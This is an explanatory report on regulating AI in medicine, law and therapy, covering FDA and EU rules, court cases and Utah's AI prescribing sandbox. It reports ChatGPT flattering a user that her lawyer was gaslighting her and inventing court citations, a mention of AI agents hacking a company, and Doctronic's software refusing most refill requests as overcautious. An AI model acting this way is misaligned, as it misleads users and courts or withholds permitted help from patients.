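The FDA places devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two products' intended use, technology and performance. Companies commonly test image-reading software on stored scans that experts have already labelled, and often do not need a new trial on patients.

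The insulin program UpDoc shows how little clinical evidence this route can require. UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how to adjust their insulin within a plan set by a clinician. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* names an older insulin program, d-Nav, as the predicate and marks clinical studies "not applicable". The agency relied on the comparison with d-Nav, software testing, and studies showing that patients and clinicians could operate the product without dangerous mistakes. Relying on this evidence is defensible for a program that applies a clinician's settings by fixed rules, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that chose doses by a method nobody could inspect.

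A new kind of device may have no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the developer can ask for a De Novo classification, in which the FDA assesses the product on its own evidence and creates a category for it. The agency authorised IDx-DR this way in April 2018. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. It was the first authorised system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without, against preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. Later eye-screening products could use IDx-DR as their predicate and take the 510(k) route.

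Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Few AI products have gone through this process. The extra work can benefit the manufacturer legally, because premarket approval blocks some lawsuits over the device's design.

Under its agreement with industry, the FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days and De Novo requests within 150. For premarket approval the target is 180 days, or 320 if outside advisers meet to discuss the product. These targets exclude time the FDA spends waiting for the company to answer questions, so the calendar time is often longer, and a De Novo request can take a year. UpDoc's review was quick, taking 85 days from the FDA's receipt of the application on 29 September 2025 to clearance on 23 December, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket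 Notification* database. None of these times include the months or years a company may spend gathering evidence before it applies.

### Updating an authorised model

Device law is designed for products that stay largely as they were when the FDA reviewed them, and a significant change normally requires another submission. AI developers, however, may want to retrain a model every few months. Since 2022 the law has therefore let a company include a predetermined change control plan in its application. In the plan, the company states which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can later make those changes without another submission.

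UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, including new insulin products, translations and new ways to enter blood glucose readings. Every modification must pass all of its software tests, and data imported from another device must match manually entered values exactly. The company must notify users and keep records of each change. Under FDA's clearance letter, a major change to the intended use still requires a new application.

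The plan also allows new dosing features, such as corrections before a meal, as long as the dosing rules remain predictable and the "core clinical decision-making" does not change. A pre-meal correction is a new way of calculating a dose, so the company and the FDA could disagree about whether adding it changes the core decision-making. California's robotaxi rules are stricter, requiring a new application for each added type of road.

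A change plan works best when someone can state in advance what a good update looks like. For a program that measures tumour size, a good update might be one that lowers the average error on a fixed set of scans. Such a test is harder to write for a system that converses freely with patients, because an update could improve its answers about insulin but worsen its advice about chest pain.

### What the FDA has authorised

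The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The earliest entry dates from 1995. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts about 76% of the devices in radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025, or 96%, had been cleared through the 510(k) pathway.

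Radiology benefits from large stores of digital images and many existing products to use as predicates. The law adds to its lead on the list, because image analysis can never qualify for the decision-support exclusion, while software that works from written records sometimes can. The list is therefore a poor guide to how much AI each branch of medicine uses, since it omits the administrative tools and exempt software that doctors may use every day.

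Authorised radiology products mostly flag, measure or sort findings for a radiologist, who signs the report. The retinal screening systems are the clearest examples of autonomous diagnosis on the list, but their autonomy is narrow. IDx-DR screens for only one disease and refers patients who test positive to an eye specialist. No authorised device works as a general autonomous doctor. Utah has permitted AI to prescribe certain drugs under a separate state scheme.

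The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device. But in June, the law firm McGuireWoods reports, UpDoc announced clearance for what it called the first medical device software to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with patients. Both statements can be true, because the program that converses with the patient is separate from the program that calculates the dose. The FDA's decision summary describes voice and text conversations but does not mention a language model, and it requires fixed dosing rules. The clearance is a precedent for putting a conversational layer around a predictable medical program, but not for letting a language model decide on treatment.

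Other products are closer to that line. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports that the FDA has cleared a program derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The program itself only finds and locates abnormalities on an X-ray. Harrison.ai wants to go further and have software draft the radiologist's report. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced in late November that the FDA had given that software breakthrough status, which offers closer contact with reviewers and priority in the review queue but does not allow the company to sell it.

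### Reviewing systems with open-ended output

Reviewers can test a retinal screening program on a few hundred patients because it gives only a few possible results. A generative system may produce a different answer each time, and nobody can list every question a patient might ask. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the discussion paper's scheme for judging risk on two scales. One measures how much the system does by itself, from offering information to acting with no supervision, and the other measures how badly a wrong output could hurt someone.

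The paper's main proposal borrows from the training of doctors. A system would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety. The developer would then check it under more realistic conditions, for example by running it on live cases without letting its answers affect care. Lenz considers this largely a new name for testing that the FDA already requires, and says the paper does not explain how a developer should set the performance targets. That is a serious gap, because a pass mark means little until someone has decided which errors matter and how often each is tolerable.

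Many medical products will also depend on a model that another company built and can change. The FDA suggests that developers of such models could file confidential technical information with the agency, which would consult it when reviewing products built on them. Filing would be voluntary, and a developer may see little reason to disclose anything for the sake of a small medical customer.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz has found the agency reluctant to do this in practice, although earlier guidance allowed it. The case for doing so is stronger with generative systems, because testing before sale can cover so little of their possible output. But monitoring helps only if someone finds the failures and can act on them. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies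 to report on their own products.

### The European Union

European device law also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, up to Class III if the result could be death or irreversible damage. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority designates to assess products. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

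Europe has no broad exclusion for decision support like the American one. A program that recommends a treatment from a patient's notes is generally a device there, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. Manufacturers must also provide a clinical evaluation, though for some products they may use existing literature or data from an equivalent device.

Europe has allowed more autonomy in radiology. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for software that reports chest X-rays by itself when it rates them as normal with high confidence. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, writes that the German company Vara gained certification in September 2026 to do the same for normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries. A CE mark does not change the staffing rules of national screening programmes, so Vara's customers still need two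 radiologists to read each mammogram where those rules require it.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Developers will have to meet standards for training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and the notified body is meant to check compliance with these and the device rules together. Changes that the developer specified in the original assessment will not require a new assessment, much as under an American change plan.

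The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's directly applicable high-risk regime and regulating their AI through device law instead. For now, the Medical Device Regulation governs whether a company may sell medical AI in the EU. A manufacturer planning a product for 2029 cannot be sure which set of AI requirements it will face.

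### Payment after approval

FDA authorisation to sell a device does not oblige insurers to pay for its use. Medicare, the US public insurer for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, pays for care that is "reasonable and necessary", which is a different test from the FDA's. A clinic also needs a billing code and a payment that covers its costs. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) notes that reimbursement has been hard to get for several kinds of digital health technology, even after authorisation.

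IDx-DR had permission for nearly three years before American clinics got a dedicated billing code for autonomous retinal screening in January 2021. Medicare set a national price of roughly $45 an exam the following year. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found 15,097 claims under that code between 2018 and June 2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most of them need regular eye exams. Claims data miss some exams, such as those patients pay for themselves, but even several times as many exams would have reached only a small fraction of these patients.

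Low payment is a plausible reason. At $45 an exam, a clinic that spent $15,000 on a retinal camera would need 333 exams to recover that cost, before paying staff or the software company. The same study found 67,306 claims for software that analyses blood flow in the heart's arteries, for which hospitals could charge far more. But comparing these two products doesn't isolate the effect of price, because heart specialists already had the scanners, while a primary care clinic usually has to find room for a camera and someone to operate it.

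The slow uptake meant that some patients missed eye exams. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes, offering half of them an autonomous eye exam during an ordinary clinic visit and referring the rest to an eye specialist. Everyone in the autonomous group completed the exam, compared with 22% of those referred. The software helped because it was available where the patients already were, but only clinics that had bought it could offer the exam.

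A US pilot called TEMPO links permission to supply medical devices with Medicare payment from the start. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, selected companies may supply certain unauthorised devices to clinicians in ACCESS, a Medicare programme that makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. They must collect data on patient outcomes, and the agency expects them to apply for authorisation later. In effect, the pilot is a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited waiver of named rules for a supervised trial.

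One participant, Limbic, offers psychological therapy by telephone with a generative AI voice. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient. A generative system can treat Medicare patients under an FDA waiver, although the agency has not yet authorised any generative device. The pilot should produce evidence about real use, which a laboratory test cannot. This evidence will be more useful if the companies compare their patients with similar people who did not use the product, since many people with depression or anxiety improve over time anyway.

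### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is a good test of what happens after approval, because the evidence for AI there is unusually strong. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is normal in much of Europe. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each exam for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the lower-risk exams and two read the highest-risk ones.

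Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all cancers found either at screening or before the next appointment, against 73.8% with standard double reading, and produced no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are found between appointments, matter because they are often more aggressive, and because a programme could raise its detection figures merely by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not materially worse on this measure. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the number of readings by radiologists.

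Transpara already had a CE mark and FDA clearance when the trial began in 2021, so a lack of product approval did not delay adoption. The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI in routine screening that same year, long before the trial's final results. Other European programmes had access to the same product under the same device law but kept two human readers. The difference must come from other factors, such as national screening rules, budgets, computer systems or the caution of the people in charge.

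Some of that caution was reasonable. The trial tested one product in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and a programme with different equipment or patients might get different results. The trial was also not designed to show whether AI saves lives, which would take many more years of follow-up. England has chosen to gather its own evidence through a trial, announced in 2025, that is due to test several AI products on nearly 700,000 women.

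In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no routine second reading for AI to replace. A clinic that adds AI may find more cancers, but it pays for the software without saving a radiologist's time. The imaging company RadNet has dealt with this by offering women an AI-assisted reading for an additional $40, which leaves each patient to decide whether it is worth the price.

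## Acts reserved to licensed professionals: law and therapy

FDA clearance lets a company sell a program that reads chest X-rays, but it does not allow the program to sign the radiologist's report. Interpreting a scan for a patient is a reserved act, one that only a licensed person may lawfully perform. Prescribing drugs, drafting a will for a client and treating depression with psychotherapy are also reserved acts in most of the United States.

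### A licence belongs to a person

A professional licence depends on facts about the person who holds it. American lawyers usually spend three years in law school, pass the bar exam and undergo a character check. They then owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, and a serious breach can end their careers. Software can meet only the exam requirement. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) points out in its complaint against OpenAI that ChatGPT has passed the bar exam but has no law licence anywhere.

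Professional discipline also works poorly for software. When a bar expels a careless lawyer, the others keep practicing and have a reason to take more care. An order against a chatbot would stop every copy at once, including those giving sound advice, and the developer might release a new version the next month.

States have not always reserved legal work for licensed lawyers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that an 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practise, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter the same right. Illinois already required a licence in 1841, when its supreme court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The court explained that the licensing law protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Companies began competing with lawyers in the late 1800s by doing legal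 paperwork, and in 1917 Illinois passed a separate law that bars corporations from providing legal services.

### When a signature is supervision

In regulated work, AI usually drafts the document and a licensed professional signs it. This saves the firm time, and the authorities can still punish the signer. How much the signature protects the client depends on how carefully the professional checks the draft.

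*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, shows that a licensed lawyer may sign AI-assisted work without checking it. A lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed the brief without having read the cases it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Similar problems have continued since. Law360's *Judge Won't Toss Cannabis Co. Rival Suit, Criticizes AI Misuse* reports that a federal judge in Florida called a company's motion "sloppy lawyering at best and an AI hallucination at worst" and warned its in-house counsel about chatbots.

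In *Mata*, the judge could tell from the signature whom to fine, but the signature did not stop the invented cases from reaching the court. To catch errors, a reviewer needs the source material, enough time to check it, the skill to do the task unaided and the freedom to reject the draft. A lawyer who signs 200 documents in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

Better software can also make review worse. If a program makes an error in a share e of its drafts and the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, then the share of documents that go out wrong is

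e × (1 − c).

Suppose a program makes errors in 10% of drafts and an alert lawyer catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of documents go out wrong. A new version makes errors in only 2% of drafts, but the lawyer has stopped expecting mistakes and catches only 10% of them, so 1.8% of documents still go out wrong. Clients are barely better off, even though the program makes one-fifth as many errors. These figures are hypothetical, but the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms give some reason to expect that lawyers would miss errors in this way.

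A regulator could measure how often professionals catch an AI's mistakes by planting errors for them to find. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes display images of weapons that are not in the bag. Legal ethics rules have no equivalent. In its 2024 opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association tells lawyers that the right amount of review depends on the tool and the task, but it sets no minimum rate for catching mistakes. Without such a measure, a bar learns that a lawyer signed work without properly checking it only after a judge or an opponent notices the error.

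### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

People who represent themselves in court don't need a lawyer's signature on their filings, and many now use chatbots. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants, although AI-detection software makes mistakes. The first prominent American lawsuit to accuse a major AI company of practising law without a licence concerns one such litigant.

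Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits under a policy that Nippon issued to her employer. She sued after Nippon stopped paying in 2021, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and that nobody could reopen the case. According to Nippon's complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted, to reopen the case.

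The judge rejected the motion about three weeks later, because second thoughts about a settlement were not a valid reason to reopen it. Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to a new lawsuit against two other companies. Nippon Life counts 30 further filings in the first case and 58 in the second. One of them cites *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that does not exist. When asked about the decision for the complaint, ChatGPT summarised it and gave the same citation.

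Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It alleges that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, helped her abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke the licensing law and to bar the company from helping Dela Torre or practising law in Illinois.

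In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her cases could deal with any bad arguments. It also said that ChatGPT improves access to justice. Kalish accuses the company of wanting it both ways. The two positions are compatible, since a law library also helps litigants without having legal skill, though a library does not assess a reader's facts or tell her that her lawyer is manipulating her.

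Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is liable for its tools under product liability law. It also cited a report in which OpenAI described a swarm of AI agents that hacked into another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Nippon needs such evidence because inducing a breach of contract requires intent. It based its licensing claim on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, not on the 1917 law on corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. OpenAI could therefore defeat that claim without the court deciding whether a company may give legal advice through a chatbot. The case was still pending in October 2026.

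The licensing claim is odd because licensing is meant to protect clients, and here the client's opponent is the one complaining. Dela Torre also had a licensed lawyer who gave her correct advice, but she preferred the chatbot's. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, told Law360 in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that", and that AI does not handle those limits. If that is the main fault, it is a fault in the product, and a licence requirement would fix it only by keeping people like Dela Torre away from chatbots altogether.

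Since 29 October 2025, OpenAI's contract with users has prohibited tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and that OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour. Users have to find the professional themselves, but the people most likely to ask a chatbot for legal help cannot afford one.

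### New York's "substantive response" test

American courts have generally allowed people to sell legal information, as opposed to advice on a particular person's problem. In 1967 a New York court convicted a non-lawyer who had published a bestselling guide to estate planning, but an appeals court overturned the conviction. In 2014 South Carolina's supreme court ruled that LegalZoom, a website that fills in legal forms from customers' answers, was not practising law. A chatbot goes further than the guide or the website because it can apply the law to whatever facts a user types in.

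The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), Senate Bill 7263, would have made companies liable if their chatbots gave "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime or unauthorised legal practice if a human gave it. The bill covered law, medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and several other professions. Users could have sued for their losses, and for legal fees if the violation was wilful. A notice that the user was talking to a machine would not have protected the company. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, argued that chatbots should be held to the same standard as a person who pretends to be a doctor.

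The main objection was that the bill covered far more than chatbots pretending to be licensed professionals. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and leads a law firm's AI practice, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that a chatbot could break the rule without claiming to be a lawyer. The bill did not define "substantive" and made no exception for tools that lawyers supervise. Roberts expected companies to switch off anything close to legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers and could bring lawyers more business. *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, also said the bill would keep chatbots from providing basic information.

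Read strictly, the bill was narrower than its critics suggested. A chatbot could have explained what a lease is, just as a neighbour can without committing a crime. But nobody knows exactly where explanation ends and practice begins, and any dissatisfied user could have asked a court to decide. A company facing thousands of possible lawsuits would probably have withheld even some lawful explanations. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, concluded that the bill might do more to increase litigation than to curb unlicensed practice.

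The *Memorandum in Support* (2026) from a New York State Bar Association committee backed the bill but objected to putting interior designers and optometrists under the same rule as lawyers. It recommended starting with the professions where bad advice does the most harm to health, safety or constitutional rights.

On 26 May 2026 senators replaced the bill's test. The New York State Senate's amended text bars a company from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional. Only the attorney general could enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and a company would not be liable if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards. The change met most of the objections but abandoned most of the bill's original aim. ChatGPT could have drafted all of Dela Torre's motions without breaking the amended rule, as long as it did not pose as a lawyer. LegiScan's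 *NY S07263* (2025) records that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June. The legislature adjourned that week without passing it.

### England's short list of reserved work

England and Wales reserve much less legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including appearing in court and conducting litigation for someone else. General legal advice is not on the list, so a company may sell it without a licence. The Act also opened ownership of firms that do reserved work to people who are not lawyers.

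In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around an AI system that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. The firm charges as little as £2 for a letter. The system needs the client's approval for each step and may not propose case law, the task that went wrong in *Mata*. The regulator checked the firm's process before it opened, as California's DMV does with a robotaxi company, and can also hold named solicitors responsible for the system's output. Debt claims are repetitive and the sums are small, so Garfield is weak evidence that the same arrangement would suit a custody dispute.

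### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois prohibits some uses of AI in therapy even by licensed professionals. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, including over the internet. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need written consent if the software records the session. They must review any treatment plan that AI drafts, and may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

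Limbic's arrangement in the federal TEMPO pilot, in which an AI voice provides therapy while a clinician remains responsible for the patient, therefore appears to be unlawful in Illinois. Good evidence that the therapy works would not change this. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults. Users with depression reported an average fall of 51% in their symptoms, a much larger improvement than in a waiting-list group. Comparison with a waiting list makes any treatment look better, and researchers monitored the conversations. But even a company with a far better trial could not offer its chatbot as therapy in Illinois, because the law includes no way to apply for approval.

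Other states have chosen lighter rules. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Utah lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are not human, and restricts what companies may do with users' data. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) describes a New York bill that would, among other things, stop chatbots from giving minors unsupervised therapy. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that the governor has since signed it and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

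There is little evidence on the Illinois law's effects, and most of it concerns companies. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an AI therapy app, was showing people in Illinois a message saying that the state had banned it and left general chatbots free to cause harm. Another app, Earkick, had changed its description of its product from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The law thus removed one specialised product and changed another's label, much as WHOOP's dispute with the FDA changed what the company said about an unchanged sensor. Neither example shows whether people in Illinois found a human therapist, turned to a general chatbot or went without help, and the law can't be judged without knowing this.

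### Who gains from licensing

Economists have long disagreed about whom licensing protects. Clients often cannot tell good legal advice from bad, even after paying for it. Clients who cannot recognise quality will not pay extra for it, so good practitioners may leave the market to cheap and careless ones. A minimum standard can prevent this, but it also reduces the number of competitors, and members of the profession often set it.

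In the 2000s North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered shops and salons to stop whitening teeth. Dentists had complained mostly about these businesses' low prices and seldom about harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that such a board can be liable under competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

The best evidence that licensing can protect the public comes from midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. The untrained midwives it excluded could kill a patient through poor hygiene, and patients had few other ways to identify them.

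Studies of modern licensing are less favourable. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) examines occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages by about 15% and cut employment by about 29%. Customers valued licensed workers more, which offset 80% of the higher prices, but workers and customers together still lost about 12% of what the occupation was worth to them. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato and colleagues, 2020) examines a website for hiring home repair workers. Where licensing was stricter, customers had fewer workers to choose from and paid more, but were no more satisfied.

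These findings apply only partly to law and therapy. Every state licenses lawyers and psychologists, so the comparison by Kleiner and Soltas leaves them out. Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure when customers cannot judge the work, and Dela Torre seems to have been satisfied with ChatGPT. Nurse practitioners, whom some states allow to work without a doctor's supervision, are a closer case. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) found that this independence lowered the price of a child's routine check-up by between 3% and 16%, with no detectable rise in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. However, nurse practitioners are themselves trained and licensed.

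Licensing keeps prices high by limiting how many people can do the work. One program can serve any number of clients, so allowing software into the market could cut prices by far more than the studies of human workers suggest. Software's quality is also easier to check. No regulator can test each of the roughly 1.3 million lawyers in the United States every year, but the results of one good test of a chatbot are useful to every buyer until the developer changes the model. This strengthens the case for testing or even licensing the software instead of relying on a human signature. But a faulty chatbot can give the same bad advice to millions of people, far more than an incompetent midwife could harm.

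The benefit of a licensing rule also depends on what people do without the software. The Legal Services Corporation estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For a tenant who would otherwise face eviction alone, a chatbot that is right most of the time may be an improvement. For Dela Torre, who had a competent lawyer, it was a poor substitute. A licensing rule that bans the chatbot for both of them protects her but leaves the tenant without help.

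## Licensing the software itself: AI prescribing in Utah and rival proposals

A state that reserves an act for licensed people can also make an exception for a particular program, as Utah has done with prescribing. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has offered residents an AI system that renews prescriptions for $4 each, under a regulatory sandbox created by the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024). In October the state let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to start patients on acne treatment. Some doctors and policy groups want to go further and give clinical software its own licence.

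### The rules Utah set aside

Doctronic operates under a contract with two state bodies, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the text is published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract does not change Utah's prescribing law, but it commits the division not to enforce parts of it. Doctronic's software may authorise prescription renewals without a licence as long as the company keeps to the terms. The company is also exempt from the requirement that telehealth services keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to them.

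Under a further waiver, the division has agreed not to discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct if they only served as the named prescriber, relying on the AI and having no direct contact with the patient. Every renewal goes out under a licensed physician's name, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page presents as assurance that an "accountable practitioner" is behind each order. An injured patient could still sue, but for those renewals the waiver largely removes the risk of losing a licence, and that risk is much of what gives a professional signature its value.

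Federal law, privacy law and patients' right to claim compensation still apply. Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state.

### From request to pharmacy

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription, and refers the case to a physician if that prescription has a different dose or schedule. The software then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in the patient's health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

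The contract lists 192 drugs and combinations, from vitamins and antihistamines to antidepressants and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The state has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets that can cause dependence, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also provoke dangerous ones.

Some of the remaining drugs, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, are safe only with regular blood tests. The software is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the right tests, but a patient may remember giving blood without knowing that the result was abnormal. Jaiswal and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2026) found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They object that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see"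 (quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. It compared the information available to the software with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair way to judge whether the software lowers standards, since clinicians often renew without speaking to the patient, though a patient's regular doctor normally has a chart to consult. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, lists better requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

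### How physician review falls away

Under the contract as signed, physicians check the renewals of the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, along with the cases the software refers to a human.

The state later tightened the first step. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 renewals separately, and the office must approve the move to the next phase. Under the original count, 250 people renewing blood pressure tablets could have allowed the software to renew antidepressants without a prior check. If the groups are the contract's nine drug classes, physicians would check 2,250 renewals before the last class moved to the next phase. Even if physicians found no serious error in 250 reviews, the true rate of serious errors could still be about one in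 80.

The contract lists several measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for any of them. Every month Doctronic must report how many requests its software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of. These reports could miss the most serious injuries, because a patient whose heart failure worsens after a prescription is wrongly renewed will probably go to a hospital and may never tell Doctronic.

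The signed contract has no insurance clause, but according to the office's current FAQ page, companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has malpractice cover.

Either the office or the company can end the trial by terminating the contract at any time and for any reason, after which the division can enforce the ordinary law again. The initial twelve months ended in October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision by the office. In November, Nonalgorithmic described the service as still operating.

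### What the trial has found

After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Physicians were still approving every renewal. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where they disagreed with its software as minor to moderate at most. An outside team tested the system by attacking it and found weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about convenience.

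In October, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state, and the radio station KUER published more detailed figures from them. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, at most two groups of drugs could have left the first phase by then.

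A low completion rate may mean that the software is careful. The state's slides describe it as generally overcautious, "which is good". But patients who are refused may have to take time off work to see a doctor, or may run out of tablets in the meantime. The pilot's main promised benefit is easier access, and a service that sends most people elsewhere provides little of it.

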